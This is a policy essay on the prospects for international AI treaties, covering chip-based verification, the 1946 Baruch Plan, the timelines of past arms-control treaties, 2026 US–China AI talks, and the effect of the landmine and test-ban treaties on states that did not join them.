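The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before a 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, gives a practical version of the verification argument. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants the two governments to keep talking, set up crisis channels and even adopt voluntary norms, but not to sign anything that binds American developers. It argues that a treaty would constrain only the side that honoured it. It says AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because counting a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) doesn't show what the model can do, and from the outside a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

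R Street cites two treaties in support. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty and built freely after the other parties had planned their navies around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street blames difficult verification and easy defection for both failures, but that explanation fits only the Soviet case. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 1934, two years before it took effect, so the other navies had warning. Coe and Vaynman consider the naval treaty a successful example of verification without inspectors, and it held down spending on large warships for over a decade. The naval case shows the risk of states leaving a treaty, which calls for different remedies than cheating does.

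The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to an AI agreement. Pathogens are small and have peaceful uses, and the treaty had no inspectorate. Coe and Vaynman's theory also predicts that AI agreements would be difficult, because anything that closely resembles civilian activity is hard to monitor. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, compare AI with nuclear technology and reach a similar view. States can observe each other's nuclear tests and missile deployments from a distance, whereas AI is already spread through the civilian economy and private companies do most of the development.

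Researchers who want a treaty propose tracking chips instead of models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most complete such scheme. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations) and monitor those above 10²². To enforce this, governments would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what the chips are doing. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

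Governments already know how to do some of what this requires. Intelligence agencies trace goods through supply chains, and the scheme would have them combine this tracing with electricity records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a handful of factories, so inspectors have something physical to look for. Computing power is therefore AI's closest equivalent to tonnage, and R Street does not discuss it.

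To check what the chips compute, the scheme relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access to data centres. It leaves the treaty's members to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that would report whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. Such a mechanism would do for a data centre what the INF sensor did for a missile plant, but it is still only a plan. Until it exists, inspectors would work among machines that may also hold company secrets or do military work. The scheme's designers admit that verification risks leaking sensitive information, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

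Computing power is also an imperfect measure of a model's capability. Algorithms improve each year, so a fixed limit on operations permits more capable models over time. The designers respond with a low limit, which DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had already exceeded by a factor of four or five. They would also restrict research into algorithms, which gives inspectors far less to count. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar problem from the 1920s. The great powers could have made limits on their armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been too high. A limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites is a smaller sacrifice, though it would still burden many universities and companies.

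R Street is right that no government can yet verify a strict limit on AI development with confidence. But it is wrong to treat this as permanent, and part of its advice would prolong the problem. It reasonably complains that earlier US–China talks used diplomats where engineers were needed, and it worries about finance officials negotiating technical matters. Yet it also lists "verifiable metrics" among the things the talks must avoid at all costs. If engineers from both countries never discuss what they could measure, the inability to verify a limit will remain a reason not to sign one.

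The verification argument also applies less to some agreements than to others. Verifying an incident-reporting scheme or a common test for models on sale requires much less intrusion than verifying a halt, so a government that opposes signing a halt today because of verification doesn't have the same reason to oppose these measures.

### The Baruch Plan

Some people fear that failed talks leave governments further apart than before. A well-known failure is the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed in December 1945 to propose a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the next month. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's terms, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces in full.

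Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium in the ground, and would license and inspect other atomic activity. Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority its know-how.

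Baruch had added the penalties himself. The State Department report he based the plan on deliberately left out enforcement to avoid implying distrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also singles out automatic punishment as a large step beyond that report.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones, within three months according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). The United States, the only country that had any, would have had to give them up before an inspectorate existed. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the bomb.

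On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946). Gromyko objected above all to losing the veto. The Soviet Union could still use its veto to block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a deal enough to make the concessions it required. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, quotes Gromyko's later verdict that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each of which might have been enough alone. They judge that by mid-1946 the American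 administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control.

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that neither side budged in the six months after Baruch's speech. Stalin's papers qualify this a little. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. The proposal may have been only for show, and the Wilson Center cautions that Stalin and Molotov may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Still, the Soviet position on paper moved towards inspection during the talks rather than hardening.

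It is less clear whether the attempt made later agreements harder to reach. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received far weaker powers than the authority Baruch had proposed. The two superpowers did not limit their own missiles until 1972. A study of the Baruch Plan that the U.S. Congress published soon afterwards called it an early and serious attempt, and presented the reasons for its failure as timely reading before the next round of talks. Eleven years passed between Baruch's speech and the agency's founding, but they included the Berlin blockade, the first Soviet bomb and the Korean War, any of which would have delayed an agreement even if Baruch had never spoken. Some of the work also lasted. The General Assembly's 1946 instructions to the commission asked for "effective safeguards by way of inspection", and the agency's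 inspections are still called safeguards.

The United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to create the UN Atomic Energy Commission and sent delegates with proposals, which complicates citing the Baruch Plan as an argument against starting without the major powers. Advocates of waiting usually ask for this kind of commitment, but in 1946 it was not enough to produce an agreement.

### What waiting has to be worth

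Governments that fail at a negotiation can usually try again, which makes the case for waiting harder to prove than it looks. Suppose that talks opened now would succeed with probability q, and that talks opened for the first time some years from now would succeed with probability p. If the early talks fail, a second attempt at that later date succeeds with probability r. Delay destroys a share d of what the treaty would have been worth. Waiting is then better only if

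p(1 − d) > q + (1 − q)r(1 − d)

If a failed early attempt does not hurt later talks, waiting cannot be the better choice as long as the early talks have any chance at all. Suppose that early talks have only a 5% chance of success, that later talks would have a 40% chance without an earlier failure, and that delay reduces the treaty's value by a quarter. Waiting is then better only if an early failure would cut the later chance from 40% to below 35%. If delay halves the treaty's value, the failure would have to cut the chance to below 32%. These drops are not enormous, and a supporter of waiting may well believe in them, but the Baruch Plan does little to show that they happen. The calculation also assumes that an early treaty would be as good as a late one. If it would be worse, that is a separate reason to wait.

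The harm from delay, d, depends on what governments are waiting for. If they are waiting for a crisis to make Washington and Beijing willing, d includes the damage from that crisis. If they are waiting for better verification, d includes the effects of changes in the technology in the meantime. Proponents of the proposed halt argue that longer delay makes it more likely that chips will spread, new suppliers will ease production bottlenecks, and AI systems will speed up AI research. Each of these would make a treaty harder to verify. Anyone who wants to wait for better verification tools therefore has to show that the tools will improve faster than chips spread.

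## Reasons to start now, and what talks achieve short of a treaty

Writing a treaty usually takes years even after the main powers have decided to try, so a government that waits for them to become willing will then have to wait through those years as well. This is a reason to start now even if Washington is not about to change its mind.

### How long treaties take

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, began as an Irish proposal that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1961. The United States submitted a draft to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own a month later. They disagreed mostly over an American plan to share nuclear weapons with NATO allies. In 1967 they presented identical texts, and the treaty entered into force in March 1970. France and China, which already had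 nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.

The treaty banning chemical weapons took longer. The disarmament conference in Geneva had discussed the subject for years before it adopted a full negotiating mandate in 1984, the year US Vice-President George Bush presented a complete draft. Delegates finished the text in September 1992, and it entered into force in April 1997.

These durations matter more for AI if it keeps advancing at its present pace. A common measure of that pace is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Some recent estimates put the doubling time of this length at about four months. The table shows how many four-month periods passed between the start of bargaining over a text and its completion.

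| Treaty | Bargaining began | Text complete | Four-month periods | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | October 1958 | July 1963 | 14 | October 1963 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | August 1965 | June 1968 | 8 | March 1970 |
| Chemical weapons | April 1984 | September 1992 | 25 | April 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | 2 | January 1989 |
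| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | 8 | Not in force |

If task length did double every four months, it would double 15 times during a five-year negotiation, growing about 33,000-fold. The longest tasks AI systems could do would go from 16 hours of human work when the talks opened to about 260 years of full-time work when they closed. This calculation is not a forecast, since such trends often change. METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable, so nobody can be sure that the best systems are still on the trend. Even so, delegates would probably finish a treaty about systems very different from those they had in mind at the start.

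The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can move quickly. But they had already spent several years negotiating a framework convention on the ozone layer, signed in 1985, and only a modest number of companies made the chemicals it restricted. The table also leaves out negotiations that never produced a text.

Someone who favours waiting could argue that these treaties took years because the rivals were unwilling for most of that time, and that the writing itself was quick. The partial test ban fits this argument well, because American, British and Soviet negotiators settled it in Moscow between 15 and 25 July 1963, after almost five years of failure. However, they had earlier work to draw on. The final treaty closely resembled a draft that the United States and Britain had presented in August 1962, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

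The chemical weapons talks fit this reading less well. In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections on its own territory, which had been the largest obstacle. The delegates already had a working text by then, but they needed five more years to finish.

In most of these cases, the leading powers were present during the early drafting. Governments that draft without the United States save time only if Washington later accepts some of their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 10% chance that events make a useful treaty impossible, that writing one takes five years, and that the United States will be willing to negotiate in three. Governments that wait will finish in eight years, with a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that a treaty is still possible. If an early draft saves two of the five drafting years, that chance rises to 53% (0.9⁶). If American negotiators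 discard the draft and start over, the early start does not improve these odds.

### What governments could lose for good

The 10% in that example stands for a real worry, that governments may later want to restrain AI and be unable to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what would stop them. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours a halt, and he models restraint on the proposed halt, with its limits on training and monitored data centres.

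He lists 15 developments that would make such a halt harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips beyond anyone's ability to track them. Only four are reversible, including states' refusal to accept international verification.

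This contrast supports starting early. Governments can change their minds in any year, as those who advise waiting hope they will, but they cannot make researchers forget an algorithm.

Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three to sixty each year. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today, the most that the proposed halt would allow, would need only 10²² in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or a little over one year at the fastest, and so escape monitoring. A treaty drafted with today's numbers could therefore be out of date before it entered into force, unless its members could lower the limits quickly. They would also have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

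A dangerous model that already exists is a harder problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a few can run the finished model. The weights of a leading open model fit in about one terabyte, which is easy to copy, and developers make many copies during training anyway. Barnett concludes that a developer who had deleted such a model could not prove it to a rival government. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use even small clusters, instead of a limited number of large ones.

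Barnett also says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how far chips can spread before tracking fails or how to tell that a model is dangerous enough. He concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable for precautions with few downsides, but the same uncertainty means he cannot say whether governments have two years or twenty to act.

His argument applies mainly to a halt or something close to it. He accepts that such monitoring matters less for rules based on legal liability or on companies reporting their safety tests. A government that wants only an incident-reporting scheme could still set one up later, though it would lose some years of reports by waiting.

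Most of what Barnett recommends doesn't need a treaty either. He wants governments to track chips, control exports of chipmaking equipment, pay for research on monitoring, and require developers to report what their models can do. The Netherlands and Japan could take some of these steps by themselves. For diplomacy, he advises concentrating on the United States and China, which he expects to bring in their own allies. *The Closing Window* therefore gives strong reasons for national precautions and for talks between the two leading powers, but only indirect support for a UN negotiation that starts without them.

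### Finding out what others would accept

Supporters of opening talks answer the common objection that nobody knows what an AI treaty would contain by arguing that negotiators seldom know this when they begin. Governments open trade talks because they broadly want more trade, though each privately has industries it means to protect, and they learn during the bargaining whether those demands are compatible. The United States and the Soviet Union left the article on inspections blank in the identical non-proliferation drafts they presented in 1967 because they had not agreed on it. Delegates to the chemical weapons talks worked from a "rolling text" with brackets around disputed passages.

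These negotiators shared a goal, and a shared goal makes an unfinished text tolerable. The talks on a pandemic agreement opened without one and produced few firm commitments. Preventing anyone from building uncontrollable AI could be such a goal for AI talks, but it is not clear that the American government shares it.

The same supporters also say it is too early to declare that China or the United States would never agree, because nobody has made them an offer. A government may accept a limit it dislikes in return for something else, and its real red lines are unknown until somebody bargains with it.

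The test ban talks support part of this. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground explosions, and the Americans had lowered their demand to seven. Years of talks had narrowed a dispute over principle to a difference of four or five inspections a year. The two sides still could not close that gap, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. Khrushchev also believed that American representatives had already told the Soviets that a few inspections would be enough, which the Americans denied. Talks can also leave a government wrongly confident that it knows the other's position.

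Governments also have good reason to conceal the minimum they would accept, since a negotiator who reveals it will probably get no more. And bargaining reveals the positions of the governments that take part, so if Norway, Kenya and Singapore began drafting without the United States, they would learn mostly about one another.

The negotiating states might learn indirectly what Washington objects to if they wrote a text specific enough to draw specific objections. When Kratsios rejected a "globalist scheme of control" at the Security Council in September, he had no draft articles to respond to. A two-page draft on reporting serious incidents would make it easier to tell whether his government objects to the duty to report or only to giving the UN a role in it.

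### What Iklé called side effects

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later directed the US arms control agency, pointed out in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) that governments often negotiate for results other than agreement, which he called side effects. Talks keep rivals in contact, can take the place of violence, and let each side gather intelligence about the other. A government may also use them to deceive an opponent, make propaganda, or impress other countries.

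The test ban talks had side effects of both kinds. In the summer of 1958, before the diplomats met, scientists from the two blocs jointly worked out how a network of about 170 land stations might detect nuclear explosions. Nobody built the network in that form, but it gave the negotiators a technical proposal to argue about. The 1962 draft was also a useful by-product, although Iklé does not list drafts.

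The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had also stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they talked. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed, with a long series of explosions that must have taken months to prepare. Its diplomats had been meeting their American and British counterparts throughout those months. The obvious label for this is deception, in Iklé's sense. The Americans, who had made fewer preparations, felt they had lost time.

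### The American and Chinese talks

Talks between the United States and China on AI have now gone on, with interruptions, for more than two years. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open them in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

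In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons (*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz). The United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, so the statement probably changed little in American practice. But Xi had now endorsed a limit on military AI, six months after a meeting in Geneva that seemed to have produced nothing. It is hard to say whether that meeting helped.

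AI has become one item in a larger economic bargain between the United States and China. Trump has met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the first two meetings with better communication on AI risks, as well as new trade bodies, a framework for cutting tariffs and an extended trade truce.

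*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman also described the talks this way, saying on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Diplomats and security officials had held the Geneva meeting, so the new talks began with different people in charge. R Street's complaint that finance officials should not handle technical matters applies here.

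#### What the two governments announced in Washington

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts of the September summit published by the U.S. and Chinese governments. Both announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said it would take place in November.

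The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials kept writing "AI" in their own text. The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it shows how each government presents the same talks to its public. The two accounts match closely on substance and give equally little detail. Neither government published a definition of an incident or any duty to report one.

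On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the sort of technical discussion that R Street found missing from earlier talks. It would fall well short of what Barnett wants from US–China diplomacy, which includes each country telling the other where its large data centres are and what its unreleased models can do.

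The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster, reports that people who knew of the preparations told Reuters that contact still depended largely on senior officials speaking directly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

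Seven or eight weeks is a short time to set up such a line. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow went into service in August 1963, ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement. But those governments had specified the equipment, the cable route and the location of each end. Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable, and it is harder to define a warning that an AI system has escaped control than to specify a telegraph circuit.

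#### What Bessent and Xinhua reported from Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives his remarks in full. This would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to a far wider range of military action.

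The Chinese version is weaker. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording could cover chatbots as well as missiles. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry also named no military limits in its account.

Neither government put the military understanding into a written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they have not explained how they would apply or monitor it. A commander who approves a whole operation and one who approves each strike would both count as involved, though the second has far more control. We can safely say only that an American cabinet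 member described an understanding that China has neither contradicted nor confirmed in the same words.

On 20 November, Trump went further and told reporters that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September, only two months earlier, he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, a position that foreign governments might have taken for a red line. He still objects to "globalist regulation" and repeated that objection during the Shenzhen trip.

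The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December, so it is unclear whether the officials met. Trump has said that Xi will come to the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). That would be their fourth meeting of the year.

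#### How the case for talking fares

The record supports the claim that talks reveal governments' positions. Since September, the American government has accepted an incident channel, proposed comparing test methods, and claimed an understanding on military decisions, all with China, its main rival. Before then, an observer could reasonably have taken Washington's rejection of global governance as a refusal to discuss AI rules with anyone. Observers have also learned that Xi will endorse human control in general terms, but his government has not repeated Bessent's specific military version.

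The 2024 Geneva round also shows that a government's contacts with another do not always survive a change of president. The Trump administration did not continue the format, and two years later the Chinese commerce ministry spoke of a first dialogue. The round left no standing secretariat or agreed draft, either of which might have carried some of the work over. When test ban talks resumed in 1963, delegates could work from the 1962 draft.

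The talks are less encouraging on speed. Thirty months passed between the Geneva meeting and Shenzhen, long enough for more than seven doublings of task length on the four-month estimate. In that time the talks produced a few sentences and a channel that did not yet work. An election and a trade war took up some of those months, so the total is weak evidence of how fast the two governments could move if they wanted to.

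Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, proposes that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. The dialogue would then move from sharing information to stating obligations, and its text would begin to resemble a treaty's.

This record gives the governments behind the Call useful but limited evidence. The two countries they most need have been talking to each other willingly, but in a forum those two control, so it doesn't show that a negotiation among other states would lead either to join.

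### Whether Beijing gains by prolonging the talks

Critics of engagement with China often say that China uses talks to buy time. They argue that Chinese officials offer meetings and friendly statements, American officials hold back new restrictions to avoid harming relations, and Chinese companies use the delay to catch up. Iklé's account of the side effects of negotiation makes this plausible, and the Soviet preparations of 1961 are a similar case.

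China has a clear motive to use the AI dialogue as a delaying tactic. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips again. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes how Xi broke with decades of protocol to greet Trump at the airport. It quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks China needs to stop the "spiral" of export controls and expects Xi's team to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration before Miami. This doesn't prove that China is using the dialogue to delay. China also has its own reasons to fear accidents and attacks involving AI, and the same official can want both to prevent these and to stop new export controls.

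One weakness in the charge is that American officials have so far kept imposing restrictions while talking. If Beijing hoped that talks would hold off new controls, it failed in November. The Commerce Department introduced new measures on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, and these also covered data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. In the same week the State Department announced a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains. Bessent said after the summit that the military understanding would not affect the competition at all.

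The Soviet case differs in the same respect. The United States lost time in 1961 because it had stopped testing while it negotiated. Neither the United States nor China has stopped developing AI for the present dialogue, so neither can exploit a pause by the other. A delay with no restraint on either side does not obviously favour China, because American companies have far more money and better chips, and Bessent himself believes that Chinese chipmakers are "many years behind". A long dialogue that achieved nothing might suit the United States just as well, since its officials could point to it whenever other governments asked for more.

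The danger would become real if the United States began to relax chip controls to keep the talks going. That is easier to imagine now that the treasury secretary runs both the AI dialogue and the trade negotiations, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Washington could guard against it by keeping export controls off the dialogue's agenda and setting a date for the incident channel to start working. If the channel wasn't working by then, American officials would have better evidence of stalling than they have now.

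## Whether rules made without a major power can change its conduct

The governments behind the Call are not part of the dialogue between the United States and China. They could still write rules and hope to influence the two powers, either by changing what they do or by persuading them to join years later. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so this influence would have to be political or economic.

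### How a rule might reach a state that rejects it

The usual explanation for how such rules could change a major power's conduct is stigma. Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) describes how this worked in the campaign against landmines. Campaigners linked mines to the much older prohibition on weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, then pressed governments to explain in public why they needed mines. A government that has to keep defending a weapon may decide that keeping it isn't worth the trouble.

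Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015) gives a theoretical reason to expect treaties to change the conduct of powerful states that oppose them. Bower treats international law as a social practice, in which a rule that most states accept changes what every government, including those that voted against it, expects others to tolerate.

Investors and customers can also penalise a company whose government has refused a rule. In 2002 Norway's government pension fund, one of the world's largest investors, excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering because it made antipersonnel mines. Singapore has never joined the mine treaty, but in 2015 the company announced that it no longer designed, produced or sold such mines. The effect of the lost investment is hard to judge, since mines were a small part of the company's business.

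Allies can also put pressure on a holdout country, for instance by refusing to take part in operations that use a banned weapon. Groups inside the holdout country can cite the rule when they lobby their own legislature.

A holdout may also stop doing something for reasons unrelated to the treaty, and people then wrongly credit the treaty. The evidence that a treaty had an effect is stronger when a government changes course after the treaty, accepts some disadvantage by doing so, and treats the banned conduct differently from similar conduct that the treaty allows.

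### Nuclear tests in the air

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed its American, British and Soviet sponsors to test only underground. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, refused to sign. China was a year away from its first test and called the treaty a fraud. Neither country has ever joined. Between 1966 and 1974 France exploded about 40 devices in the atmosphere over Polynesia. China carried out more than 20 atmospheric tests, the last in October 1980, and promised in 1986 not to resume them.

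France changed its conduct only after Pacific countries put pressure on it over fallout. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice, Australian unions boycotted French trade, and New Zealand sent a frigate towards the test site with a cabinet minister on board. The court told France to avoid spreading fallout over the two countries while the case was pending, but France tested that summer and again the next. In 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground. The court held that this promise was binding and closed the case without deciding whether atmospheric tests were illegal.

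The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty probably helped a little to end atmospheric testing by France and China, which never signed it. More than 100 states had signed, so Australia could argue that the world had come to reject atmospheric tests. But people around the Pacific would have objected to fallout anyway, and both countries could test underground instead, as France had already done in Algeria and China had done since 1969. The United States and the Soviet Union, which obeyed the ban, each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and all four countries kept their nuclear weapons.

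No state is known to have tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980. Even North Korea, which never joined the treaty, has tested only underground. The norm against atmospheric testing could explain this, but governments have their own reasons to test underground, since a well-sealed explosion releases much less debris for foreign laboratories to analyse.

The two leading nuclear powers belonged to this treaty from the beginning, and the countries that stayed out had small arsenals or none. The closest AI equivalent would be a deal between the United States and China that some third country refused to join, whereas the governments behind the Call would attempt nearly the opposite.

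### The late arrivals to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France and China joined in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. Joining required little of France and China, because the treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a device before 1967, so both could keep their arsenals. Advocates of starting early can cite them as holdouts that eventually joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel could join only by disarming, and none of them has joined.

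The timing also suggests other causes. France announced its decision in June 1991 and China in August, as the Cold War was ending and shortly after the Gulf War had led inspectors to Iraq's secret weapons programme. China also wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. By then the treaty had about 140 members, which may have made staying outside more awkward, but its text had not changed since 1968.

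American pressure seems to have affected French and Chinese conduct more than membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. France promised in 1968 to behave as though it had joined, but in the mid-1970s it agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants that could separate plutonium. Both deals collapsed after the United States objected. In 1995, three years after China joined, a Chinese company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for machines that enrich uranium. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that inspectors could not visit.

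The three states that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their weapons despite restrictions on nuclear trade. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main supplier countries tightened their export rules, and from 1992 they refused to sell reactors to states that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspection. India tested again in 1998. In 2008 the suppliers exempted it from the rule in return for inspections at some of its civilian plants and a promise not to resume testing. The restrictions won some concessions from India but did not make it disarm.

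The best statistical evidence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works concerns states that joined it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that countries with no interest in these weapons are more likely to join. This is encouraging for an agreement that key states will sign, but it is little evidence of how an agreement would affect those that won't.

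### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty is a closer model for the governments behind the Call, because the United States, Russia and China all stayed out. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to sign a ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. On 3 December 1997, 122 states signed. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the treaty as a precedent.

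The treaty has worked well among its members. Of the 162 states bound by it, 157 report that they hold no stockpile, and 94 have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

#### What the outsiders did

More than 50 states have made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, including four that never joined the treaty banning them (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). These figures come from *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It counted 12 states outside the treaty that still made mines or kept the option open. A year later Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, counted 15. India reportedly began receiving 700,000 mines of a new domestic design at the end of 2021, and South Korea is due to start mass-producing an artillery-fired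 mine in 2030 or 2031.

A revised figure for China accounts for about 105 million of the apparent fall of 110 million mines in the campaign's stockpile figures. In 1999 the campaign estimated that states outside the treaty held about 160 million mines, and it now thinks the total may be below 50 million. It had once put China's stockpile at 110 million, but in 2014 China told it that the number was less than five million. China may have destroyed most of its mines, or it may never have had so many. The campaign is unsure how China counted.

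Trade in mines almost stopped. From the start of its reports in 1999 until the United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, the campaign did not conclusively document any transfer between states. It attributes the halt to its own movement and to the stigma created by the treaty. Stigma may well be part of the explanation, but the United States suspended its exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The campaign was founded that month, and its founders included an American veterans' group. Here, domestic pressure came before the international rule and helped to produce it.

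Later American policy has changed with presidents and wars.

| Date | American decision on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| October 1992 | Suspends exports |
| 2014 | Barack Obama ends production and purchases |
| 2020 | Donald Trump lifts the restriction on production |
| June 2022 | Joe Biden restores it, with exceptions for Korea |
| November and December 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
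| December 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allows their use in any conflict |

The best evidence that the treaty itself mattered to Washington is the wording of Biden's 2022 policy, which promised that outside Korea the United States would not help anyone do what the treaty prohibits, and referred to the treaty by name. American officials also gave Ukraine antitank mines, which the treaty permits, for some time before sending any antipersonnel mines, which it bans. They sent the first antipersonnel mines nearly three years into the war. Part of the delay may be because Ukraine belonged to the treaty and could not lawfully accept them.

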